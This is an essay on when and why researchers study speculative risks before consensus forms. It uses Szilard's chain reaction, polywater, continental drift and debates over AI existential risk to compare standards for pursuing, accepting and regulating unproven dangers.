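# Studying speculative risks before scientific consensus forms

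## What does it mean to study a risk before scientists agree that it is real?

Researchers sometimes study a possible danger years before most of their colleagues agree that it exists. The danger may come from a technology that hasn't been built or a substance that can't yet be made in quantity, so the early work relies on argument, analogy and small experiments. Much of it turns out to be wrong. Philosophers and historians of science have asked when such work is reasonable and what happened to the people who did it. The same questions now apply to research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI).

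A *speculative risk* is a possible harm supported more by argument than by direct evidence. It is usually also a *marginal topic*, one that most researchers in the relevant discipline consider not worth their time or not respectable. It lacks *scientific consensus*, which is broad agreement among the relevant specialists that a claim is established. Someone judging a speculative risk can make a *false negative* error by dismissing a risk that is real, or a *false positive* error by acting on one that is not. Nuclear physics in the 1930s provides an example of the first error and water chemistry in the 1960s an example of the second, though both cases are less clear-cut than the usual accounts suggest.

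### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, reviewed 25 years of work on splitting atoms before the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature* signed A. F., ends its summary of his speech with a warning to people who hoped to draw power from atoms: "such expectations are the merest moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read the remark in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row in London when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If an atom of some element split when it absorbed a neutron (a particle without electric charge) and released two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. The eightieth doubling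 alone would produce about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a large enough lump of such an element, the chain reaction would sustain itself.

In the popular version, the idea came to Szilard the next day. The historian Jardine points out in *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* that Szilard told the story two ways, one of which puts the idea in early October, after weeks of brooding. She thinks the later date is more plausible.

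Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, but he wrongly extended his judgement to every possible source of atomic power. According to Backreaction's *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011), a post on a physics blog, he had in mind the proton beams of a new accelerator, which on average used far more energy than they released. He even predicted in the same speech that the neutron would prove a powerful research tool. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument the post reports, thinks that Rutherford saw the prospect of a weapon and deliberately played it down. That is hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, an expert's public dismissal can be a poor guide to what the expert believes.

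For the next five years, Szilard seemed to be failing. He suspected beryllium because the published mass of helium was wrong, but beryllium turned out to be stable. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that "you will have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard wanted to test all ninety-two elements and estimated the cost at £2,000, which the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to raise. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He then tried indium, which also failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Sixteen days later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiments that revealed the fission of uranium. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal by telegram, borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon at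 Columbia University.

### Polywater

Polywater is a contrasting case. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, at a technological institute in Kostroma, northeast of Moscow, let water vapour condense in hair-thin glass tubes. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), he found some weeks later that the liquid in a tube had separated into two parts, the lower one denser than water. Boris Deryagin, an eminent Moscow chemist, took over the research. His group reported a thick fluid that froze at −40 or −50 °C and boiled between 200 and 300 °C (accounts differ). When Deryagin presented the work at Nottingham in 1966, he got a few polite questions. Only one British scientist, Brian Pethica of Unilever, took an interest and went home to repeat the work.

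Three years later the topic was no longer marginal. Ellis Lippincott, a respected American spectroscopist, and his colleagues reported in *Science* in June 1969 that the fluid's spectrum matched no known substance. They proposed that its water molecules had linked into a honeycomb, and named it polywater. The same year, according to Slate (2013), the US Office of Naval Research held a symposium on it, reportedly for Americans only, because the military did not want to fall behind the Soviet Union.

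For a few months, polywater was also a speculative catastrophic risk. Deryagin believed that it was the most stable form of water, which implied that ordinary water would turn into polywater on contact. The physicist Frank Donahoe warned of this danger in *Nature* in October 1969. He called polywater "the most dangerous material on earth" and wanted laboratories to handle it like a deadly virus until somebody had established that it was safe.

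Polywater turned out to be contaminated water. Rousseau (1992), the chemist who did most to show this, recalls in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* that his first sample burned to a black char under a laser, which water does not do. Chemical analysis then found up to 60 per cent sodium in his specimens. Polywater's defenders granted that his samples were contaminated but insisted that theirs were not, so he turned to the infrared spectrum, the evidence they relied on most. If the spectrum came from vibrating hydrogen and oxygen atoms, it should have changed when polywater was made from heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have about twice the usual mass, but it stayed the same. Rousseau then wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt after a game of handball and put it in the spectrometer, and its spectrum looked strikingly like polywater's. Sweat was probably not the whole explanation, since London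 South Bank University notes that some samples contained only silica. Rousseau published in 1971, after which nearly all research on polywater stopped, and Deryagin gave up two years later.

People could doubt the danger without using a spectrometer. Rousseau's colleague Sergio Porto had reasoned that the tiny pores found everywhere in nature ought to produce polywater. If polywater were also as stable as Deryagin claimed, the oceans should have turned into it long ago. The claimed stability, which made polywater frightening, was therefore also the best reason to think that it did not exist.

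The false alarm over polywater cost millions of dollars in research spending, according to *Distillations*. Diamond (2009), in *The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project*, compared scientists who had written on polywater with scientists who never had, and found that the first group received fewer citations afterwards, whether they had argued for it or against it. He valued the loss at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime, a real but not ruinous penalty.

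At Christmas 1938, the chain reaction had one persistent advocate, and he had just asked to withdraw his patent. In the summer of 1969, polywater had partial confirmation from a British laboratory, a spectrum in *Science* and the attention of the US Navy. Anyone who judged the two ideas by their support at those dates would have been wrong about both. But unpopularity is not a sign that an idea is true. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Price (2022), who wants scientists to be kinder to their mavericks, concedes that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated by later work.

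### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To *accept* a theory is to treat it as true, or as established enough to build on. To *pursue* it is to work on it, which a scientist can do without having accepted it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on Laudan and borrows a fuller description of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein: stating a hypothesis precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Achinstein's description does not include judging whether the hypothesis is true, or even probable.

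*What Should We Do in Science?*, from the University of Turku, summarises Laudan's historical reason for distinguishing between accepting a theory and working on it. Every new research tradition starts out less acceptable than its established rivals, because they have decades of successes and it has none. If scientists worked only on theories they accepted, no new tradition would develop enough to earn acceptance. So there must be good reasons to work on an idea that isn't yet well supported, though philosophers disagree about what those reasons are.

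The standards for investigating a theory differ from the standards for believing it. Duerr and Fischer observe that a loose analogy can be a good reason to look into a theory, even though it would be a poor reason to believe it. Rival ideas can also coexist more easily while people are only exploring them. Physicists study simplified models that they know to be false, because they learn from them.

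Both historical cases show the difference between pursuing an idea and accepting it. Szilard pursued the chain reaction for five years without treating any particular element as proven, and he dropped beryllium and indium when they failed. Pethica took a similar approach to polywater. The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* recounts that he confirmed some of Deryagin's measurements in April 1969 but warned that the liquid might be just an impure solution. Two months later, Lippincott's team accepted polywater as a new form of water, based on a spectrum and samples too small for a proper chemical analysis. Rousseau had begun as an enthusiast who wondered whether polywater might extend human life. Premature acceptance was the worst error in the polywater affair, and researchers exposed it by investigating the substance.

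Much of the dispute over speculative risks confuses accepting that a risk is real with thinking it worth investigating. A sceptic says there is no evidence for the danger, an advocate replies that it is too serious to ignore, and each thinks they have answered the other. But a lack of evidence is a reason not to accept the danger, which leaves open whether anyone should investigate it, and the danger's seriousness is a reason to investigate without making it more likely. Price makes a related complaint about the treatment of cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear reactions can occur near room temperature. He takes the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence as a reason to be slow to believe, and objects when scientists use it as permission not to look.

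Outsiders can also easily mistake signs that people are pursuing an idea, such as funding and symposia, for signs that the idea is sound. American military interest in polywater reflected worry about the Soviet Union at least as much as confidence in the chemistry.

Still, not every idea deserves pursuit. Although lack of proof is a weak objection to a research project, there is a strong objection if the time would be better spent elsewhere. While Deryagin was still defending polywater, Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported that the chemist Robert Davis, who worked with Rousseau, had raised this objection to research on it.

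### Why a risk is not like other hypotheses

Most unproven hypotheses can wait. Science generally relies on researchers having time to argue, repeat each other's experiments and sort the good ideas from the bad. If chemists take ten years too long to settle the structure of a molecule, they lose only those ten years. Price worries that with catastrophic risks from new technologies, the delay itself could be disastrous. Such risks are novel and rare, so data are scarce, and conclusive evidence may come only when the harm occurs.

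A conversation at Columbia in early 1939 shows how this changes the meaning of scientific caution. Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Enrico Fermi, who had independently thought of the chain reaction, to keep the subject secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Pressed to explain, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi objected that a 10 per cent chance is not remote if it could mean death, and said he would be alarmed to hear such odds from a doctor. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, which guarded against a false positive, while Szilard wanted to guard against a false negative by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

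A little arithmetic brings out what divided them. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *L* the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. On a simple reckoning of expected costs, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

At Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent, any precaution that cost less than a tenth of the possible loss was worth taking. A scientist would normally want a much higher probability before believing a claim.

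We should not rely too much on the formula, because nobody knows how to estimate *p* for a speculative risk. If *L* is large enough, almost any *p* justifies action, so the possible loss of the oceans would have justified nearly any precaution against polywater. We therefore cannot distinguish Szilard's warning from Donahoe's by the stakes alone. Somebody has to examine the mechanism, as Rousseau did with his heavy water.

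Szilard's precaution was secrecy, which is another way that studying a risk can differ from studying an ordinary hypothesis. Scientists normally establish a claim by publishing the evidence for it, but Szilard feared that publication would help Germany build a bomb. On 2 February 1939, a month before he first saw neutrons from uranium, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to propose that physicists keep any such results private. He was already acting on an idea he had not yet confirmed, which goes beyond pursuing it but falls short of accepting it. The plan failed because Joliot's group published in March, and the Columbia physicists then decided to publish too, partly because Rabi wrongly believed that word of their results had already spread.

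A successful warning also prevents the catastrophe that would have proved it right. If every laboratory had followed Donahoe's advice and sealed its polywater away, the oceans would have stayed as they were and he could have claimed the credit, even though polywater was harmless and they would have stayed that way without any precautions. A catastrophe follows only if the danger is real and nobody prevents it. When none occurs, people may have averted a real danger, heeded a false alarm or ignored one, so they cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was wise or foolish.

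The difficulty is greatest for an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because after extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. In conversations in 2012, Price remarked that some of these topics had a reputation as "a bit flakey", and he later helped to found a research centre at Cambridge to study such risks. Researchers on AI risk and other controversial topics spoke at the centre's 2017 workshop on scientific culture. Much of the technical work on AI risk concerns *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Anyone considering a topic of this kind faces three questions: whether to begin, how to work while there is too little evidence to correct mistakes, and what past cases show when false claims such as polywater are counted along with real discoveries such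 as the nuclear chain reaction.

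## When is an unproven idea worth working on?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought of research as a problem in economics. Hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", he wrote (quoted in Duerr and Fischer), and checking even one takes time, energy and money. Scientists therefore have to choose what to investigate before they know which ideas are true. They are judging what philosophers now call *pursuit-worthiness*, or how much an idea merits further work, whether or not it is probably true. Later accounts differ on whether to judge this by an idea's recent progress, its fit with other knowledge or its likely return on effort.

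### Speed, coherence and cost

According to Larry Laudan, it is always rational to pursue a research tradition that is making progress faster than its rivals, even if the rivals have solved more problems in total. Galileo's physics probably explained less than Aristotle's, but it soon solved problems that the Aristotelians had failed to solve. John Dalton's early atomic theory faced serious anomalies, but it predicted that chemicals combine in fixed ratios, which the dominant chemistry of the day did not.

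Judging a theory by its speed of progress is a problem because speed depends on how many people work on it. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated until the mid-1950s and then revived. If only fast-moving theories merited work, physicists would have been right to abandon it for some thirty years. However, Šešelja notes in her doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach to Methodology*, that Laudan offered fast progress as a sufficient reason to pursue a theory, not a necessary one. A slow theory might still deserve attention for some other reason. That leaves his rule with no guidance about slow theories, and a marginal topic is almost always slow because almost nobody works on it.

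Šešelja and her colleague Christian Straßer argue that it helps to have alternative theories available, because even the best theories may fail. They borrow the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of scientists as sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. To choose among alternatives, they relax the criteria by which the philosopher Laurence BonJour judged whether a set of beliefs is coherent. A new theory is promising if it explains something important that its rivals explain badly or not at all, and if a few unified hypotheses do most of the explaining. Links to established theories in other fields also count in its favor. Contradicting the dominant theory in its own field doesn't count against it, since the dominant theory may be the one that is wrong.

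Unsolved problems don't rule a theory out either, if its supporters can say how they would work on them. Šešelja and Straßer call this the theory's programmatic character. Over time, they expect supporters to solve the problems they had a plan for and find plans for the rest. Niels Bohr's model of the atom combined principles that contradicted each other, but it predicted experimental results far better than any competitor and came with a plan for better models. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus had passed close to the Earth about 5,000 years ago, and that this explained events such as the parting of the Red Sea. His theory conflicted with Newton's laws and had neither successes nor a sound method to make up for this.

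Duerr and Fischer return to Peirce's economics. They weigh the value of a project's possible results, and the likelihood of reaching them, against the effort required. They treat virtues such as explanatory power as signs of a valuable result. Simplicity, or a resemblance to theories scientists already know how to handle, suggests that the work will take little effort. Their account therefore leaves room for deliberately false models, which would do badly on Šešelja and Straßer's criteria because nobody expects them to become acceptable. The projects most worth the effort are those that would be valuable whatever the result. Before 2012, for example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

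The weakness of this account is that it has no formula for weighing the virtues. Competent, impartial judges must weigh them, and may rationally disagree. Duerr and Fischer conjecture that the judges' verdicts will converge, because most judges would name the same past theories as models of success. That looks optimistic for marginal topics, because the people best qualified to judge have often already decided that the topic is not worth their time.

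### The case of continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. He was challenging two older theories. Permanentists believed that continents and oceans had stayed in place since early in the Earth's history. Contractionists believed that the Earth had shrunk as it cooled, and that collapses of the crust had turned some land into sea floor. Both struggled to explain why similar fossils turned up on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and why mountain chains and coalfields seemed to continue from one shore to the other. Permanentists had to dismiss the geological matches as accidents. Contractionists supposed that sunken land had once connected the continents, but continental rock is too light to sink into the denser ocean floor. Physicists had also found radioactive material throughout the crust, and its heat made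 it doubtful that the Earth was cooling as much as contractionism required.

Wegener could not adequately explain what moved the continents. The forces he proposed were real but nearly a million times too weak. Many geologists rejected his theory, and some thought it did not deserve further work. In the 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor wells up at ocean ridges and carries the continents with it. New evidence from the seabed supported him, and geologists soon accepted that continents move.

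Historians and philosophers of science generally agree that geologists were right not to accept continental drift when Wegener first proposed it. Šešelja and Erik Weber conclude that it was still worth pursuing, and that the geologists who denied this were irrational. Drift explained the matches across the Atlantic better than either rival theory. Wegener also had a partial answer to how continents could move. He estimated that the ocean crust was at most 5 kilometres thick and the continental blocks about 100, so the continents would move mainly through a fluid layer beneath the ocean crust. He was wrong, but his model was consistent with what geologists knew in the 1920s and pointed to what they should examine next. Arthur Holmes then suggested that radioactive heat drove slow currents in the Earth's mantle, which moved the continents. Alexander du Toit found further similarities between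 the coasts of South Africa and South America.

Laudan's rule fits this history only in part. Drift was advancing in the 1920s and 1930s, but in the 1940s hardly anyone worked on it and it made no significant progress. A geologist in 1945 who went by recent progress would have found no reason to work on it, less than twenty years before it was accepted. Šešelja and Straßer can avoid this result because they consider the number of researchers and their funding when judging whether a theory has grown fast enough. Henry Frankel, who applied Laudan's framework to drift, concluded that only scientists who believed in its promise should have pursued it, but this leaves open whether they had good reason to believe in it.

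One difficulty with judging a theory by its coherence is that people may disagree about what it has to cohere with. *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* (published online in 2023) applies a formal theory of explanatory coherence to the same dispute. Wegener's hypotheses were highly coherent from his own perspective, but from his opponents' perspective they clashed with much that was generally known. Šešelja concedes that scientists must interpret her criteria by the standards of their time, and that the criteria may not be enough when those standards are in dispute. In the case of drift, the disagreement matters more for acceptance than for pursuit, because an opponent could insist on every clash and still admit that nobody else had a good explanation of the fossils.

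Duerr and Fischer leave detailed case studies to others, but their approach clearly applies to continental drift. If a few geologists could look for further evidence with only some fieldwork, and success would have changed the whole of geology, the work was worth doing even for someone who thought Wegener was probably wrong.

Because continental drift turned out to be true, it makes any account of pursuit-worthiness that recommends it look better than it should. The same criteria would probably have recommended some failures, such as polywater in 1966, when it was an unexplained fluid that chemists could test. We therefore cannot judge an account only by how many of the ideas it favoured came true.

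### What is it worth to study a danger?

Geologists could gain only knowledge from studying continental drift, but people also study a danger to decide what to do about it. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that calling an idea worth pursuing makes little sense without saying who would pursue it and for what goals. The goals may be practical as well as scientific. A project that makes sense for a whole research community may be a bad choice for one scientist.

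When the goal is to avoid harm, a study is useful when it changes decisions. Economists call this usefulness the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. All the numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a possible disaster has a probability of 1 per cent and would cost 10,000 units. A precaution costs 200 units and would halve the loss. Taking it now gives a 1 per cent chance of saving 5,000 units, or 50 units on average. That is less than the precaution costs, so nobody acts.

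Now suppose researchers can run a study first. If the danger is real, the study detects it 80 per cent of the time. If it is not real, the study gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Chance of this result | Probability that the danger is real | Average saving from the precaution | Is it worth 200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | – | 1% | 50 | No |
| Study raises an alarm | 10.7% | 7.5% | 374 | Yes |
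| Study raises no alarm | 89.3% | 0.2% | 11 | No |

Most alarms are false: of the 10.7 per cent, 9.9 come from cases in which there is no danger. Even after an alarm, then, the danger is probably not real. But the precaution pays for itself at any probability above 4 per cent (200 divided by 5,000), and 7.5 per cent is well above that. If people take the precaution only after an alarm, their average gain is

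0.008 × 5,000 − 0.107 × 200 = 18.6 units.

The study is therefore worth doing if it costs less than 18.6 units, although the precaution was not worth taking without it.

The study's value depends entirely on how well it separates real dangers from imaginary ones. As the rate of false alarms rises, each alarm is weaker evidence of danger, and people pay for more needless precautions. Once the rate passes about 19 per cent, an alarm no longer lifts the probability of danger above 4 per cent, so nobody would act on it and the study is worth nothing. A study that is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the danger is real is worthless however terrible the disaster would be, because its result cannot change what anyone should do.

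High stakes therefore justify a study only if it can discriminate. Szilard's experiment with uranium and Rousseau's with heavy water both could.

### The argument from stakes

Some philosophers think that the size of a possible disaster affects what scientists owe to the people who might suffer it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He hoped the title would become a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He was responding partly to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday.

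Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds people responsible for considering what will happen if they are wrong. Emergency room doctors admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas decides against exempting scientists from considering the consequences of their errors, because she wants to hold them to the same standards as everyone else.

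Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

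*Challenger* shows why the engineers should not have had to prove that the seals would fail. But it is an easy case, because the people giving the warning had designed the part in question, as Price acknowledges, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. His slogan also leaves out the downsides of the precaution. A low standard of proof makes sense when a false alarm does little harm. When it does a lot of harm, the courtroom is a better comparison than the emergency room, and those who want to act may have to prove their case.

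Price proposes an extremely low bar for taking existential risk from AI seriously. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights. He infers that anyone who wants to set the risk from AI aside, even an expert in the field, must make an exceptionally strong case. That is a fair demand on someone who wants research on the subject to stop, but it is harder to defend when someone merely opposes a particular, expensive law.

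### Pascal's wager and rival risks

If the bar for studying an idea falls as the stakes rise, it is hard to see where it stops falling. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. Some people assign human extinction an almost unlimited cost because it would prevent all future lives. For them, any probability above zero would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority all the time, and a researcher could use the same reasoning to justify studying anything.

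The value-of-information example does not remove this problem. If we cut the probability to one in a million and raise the loss to 100 million units, the average loss stays the same and the study is worth about 20 units, slightly more than before. But at one in a billion the study would be worth nothing, and somebody who has just thought of a bizarre catastrophe cannot tell these two probabilities apart. They also usually have no study in mind that would come out differently if the catastrophe were a real possibility. Inventing a danger is much easier than inventing a good test for it, so asking for the test first would exclude most of the far-fetched cases. It would also exclude any real dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, which is a serious drawback.

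Even a study that can discriminate has to compete for money and researchers. Šešelja and colleagues describe a research centre where one of the most promising projects would use up the whole budget. The centre may do better to fund two cheaper projects, even if one of them is less promising. Ranking dangers by the harm they could do is therefore a poor way to allocate research effort. It would be better to rank studies by how much they would improve later decisions relative to their cost. Studies of a very large danger may rank low if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

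Price accepts that time and money are limited. He answers that researchers should study the immediate and long-term risks of AI together, partly because today's decisions about a technology can restrict what people can do about it later. This reasoning works for risks with a common source, but it doesn't help a funder who must choose between unrelated risks such as AI and asteroids.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

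Narayanan and Kapoor also object that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are not good enough to use in policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can work out how often large asteroid impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable record or theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of its probability guesswork.

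In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other kinds of events, the median was 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

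Forecasters' track records are very little help in deciding whom to trust about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so exaggerates some dangers ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. If forecasters as a group overestimate the chance of extinction, nobody could tell from their scores.

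Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such numbers to justify restrictions on AI development, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they can reasonably be expected to accept, and a guess is not enough. They do not object to such forecasting as an academic activity, and they favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

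A few weeks later, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments have long acted on dangers they could not quantify precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a *maximin* strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. He also argues that the estimates of extinction risk have some basis. A forecaster can estimate the chance that researchers build AI more capable than humans, the chance that it then acts against human interests, and the chance that humanity dies out as a result, and multiply the three to get the probability of extinction. Each step has some precedent, such as AI systems that already misbehave or native animals that invasive species have wiped out.

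Tokson is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing, but both of his methods still depend on uncertain estimates. Maximin ignores probabilities, so he has to limit it to non-trivial risks, and identifying those requires the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors. If each of three estimates could be five times too high or too low, their product could be 125 times too high or too low. Tokson relies heavily on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. That is more than three times the median among the tournament's experts, which suggests that estimates depend greatly on who is asked and how.

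Narayanan and Kapoor also overreach when they say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies would raise it.

Tokson's list of components is more useful to researchers than to regulators. Researchers can observe whether particular AI systems act against their developers' intentions, even though nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction. The results might be alarming or reassuring, and researchers can do this work without first agreeing on a probability for the whole scenario.

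### A lower bar for research than for regulation

If we keep the costs and error rates from the earlier example but vary the probability, the precaution becomes worth taking at 4 per cent. The study, leaving aside its own cost, starts to be useful at about 0.5 per cent. It stays useful up to about 16 per cent, above which people should take the precaution even after a reassuring result. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of thirty could therefore agree to pay for the study while disagreeing about whether to take the precaution.

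This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor on research, because a very rough estimate may be enough to decide whether a study is worthwhile. It does not answer them on regulation, because that decision depends on whether the true figure is above or below 4 per cent, and experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold cannot settle that.

The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. When researchers chase a false danger, they mainly lose their own time and their funders' money, as happened with polywater. A mistaken regulation burdens people who may never have believed in the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the people and companies that benefit from openly released AI models and would have to give them up. But failing to regulate a real danger can also harm people who had no say, and the harm may be permanent. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the regulation,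 with a ban on a technology needing more than a measure that burdens people little and that a government can easily reverse.

Price and his opponents disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly setting standards of evidence for different decisions. Price asks how sure people must be before they dismiss a danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much a government must show before it restricts what people do. A danger can be too serious to dismiss but too poorly understood to justify severe restrictions, which is a good reason to fund research on it.

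Research takes time, but the example assumes that the result will arrive early enough to prevent the disaster. Suppose the precaution comes too late to help in a quarter of the cases where the study correctly raises an alarm. The study's value then falls from 18.6 units to 8.6, and if this happens in nearly half of those cases, the study is worth nothing. A government that expects slow results therefore has more reason to take cheap precautions in the meantime, and researchers have more reason to start early.

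## Why do researchers stay away from marginal topics?

Some studies are worth doing even though the danger they examine is probably not real, and they are worth more if they start early. Such studies can still fail to attract researchers, partly because of stigma. But researchers would neglect some of these topics even without stigma, because studying them can be bad for the scientist even when it is good for science.

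### Ten researchers and two approaches

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches to a problem. If every scientist works on the approach most likely to be right, the community has no developed alternative when that approach fails. Kitcher thought ambition could help, because someone who joins a less popular approach has fewer rivals for the credit.

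An invented example shows how far ambition helps. Ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem, only one of which can be right. The mainstream approach has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the long shot has 30. Even the right approach needs people: if *n* researchers work on it, they find the answer with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/2), so each extra person adds less than the one before. With *n* people on the mainstream approach and *m* on the long shot, the community's chance of success is

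0.7(1 − e^(−*n*/2)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−*m*/2)).

Scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, a custom philosophers call the priority rule. If everyone working on an approach is equally likely to be first, each person's expected credit is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it.

| Mainstream | Long shot | Community's chance of success | Expected credit per person, mainstream | Expected credit per person, long shot |
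|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.070 | – |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.111 | 0.065 |

Suppose all ten researchers start on the mainstream approach. The first to switch to the long shot raises her expected credit from 0.07 to 0.12, and a second also gains by switching. A third would not, because her expected credit would fall from 0.086 to 0.078. Two people therefore switch out of ambition, which raises the community's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.88.

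The best split of ten researchers is six on the mainstream approach and four on the alternative, but researchers who each seek credit cannot reach it. When eight people work on the mainstream approach, the eighth adds less than one percentage point to the community's chance of success. She stays because she can still expect a full share of the credit, even though her colleagues would have earned most of that share without her.

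Michael Strevens, another philosopher, later defended the priority rule on similar grounds. He argued that society gains little when a second team makes the same discovery, so it makes sense to reward only the first and let researchers choose their projects accordingly.

If a moderate stigma halves the credit for success on the long shot, the first person to leave the mainstream can expect only 0.06, less than the 0.07 she can expect by staying. Nobody leaves, and the community's chance of success falls by 18 percentage points, back to 0.70.

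In the example, everyone agrees on the odds. If the long shot had a 0.3 per cent chance of being right instead of 30, all ten researchers should stay where they are, and a stigma that kept them there would do no harm. Disputes about marginal topics are usually about which of these two situations the community is in.

### Why caution pays

A researcher who has nothing to show after three years may have taken a brave risk or been lazy. Colleagues at other universities usually can't tell which, but their opinion decides whether she gets a job. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that this makes caution hard to avoid. To encourage hard work, scientists have to reward published results more than failures, but this also discourages risky projects because they fail more often.

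In the model's main numerical example, a researcher chooses a level of effort *e* and a level of risk *r*, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of a published result is *r*, so the project's expected value is *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*). This peaks at 0.25 when the researcher works as hard as possible and takes a risk of one half. Researchers in the model dislike both effort and uncertain incomes. When they set the rewards to suit themselves, they work less and take fewer risks, and the expected value falls to 0.203, about a fifth below the maximum.

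A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could reach 0.25 by rewarding major results much more than minor ones. Researchers largely govern themselves, and they don't adopt this scheme because they would be worse off, with more of them ending up with very little. This conflict between discovery and researchers' welfare would disappear if everyone could see how hard each person worked, because the community could then reward all hard workers equally and treat failure as bad luck.

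Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case where effort affects only the chance of publication. A second numerical example, in which effort also improves the quality of results, supports the same conclusion, but they cannot rule out exceptions. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project.

Funding agencies add to the caution because they judge research before anyone has done it. Bergstrom told the science journalist George Musser (2026, *Risky Business*) that researchers blame the agencies for refusing to fund risky work, while the agencies blame researchers for not proposing it. He also recalled a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80 per cent of the projects in a programme for high-risk research had produced major advances, but projects with that success rate cannot have been very risky.

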